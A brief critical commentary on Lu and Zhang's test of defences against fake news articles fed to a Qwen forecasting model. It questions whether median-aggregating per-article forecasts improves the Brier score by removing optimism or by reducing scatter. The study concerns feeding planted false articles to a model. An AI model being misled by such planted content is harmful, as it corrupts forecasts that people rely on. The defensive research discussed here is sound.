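Lu and Zhang's test of defences against fake news articles could help explain their models' bias. In one defence, Qwen made a separate forecast from each article and one without any articles, and the system took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222 even when there were no fake articles. Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to removing the optimism that comes from reading many articles at once, but taking a median can also reduce scatter. If they are right, Qwen's mean forecast should have fallen from 0.49 towards the base rate of 0.15, but they don't report the new mean.
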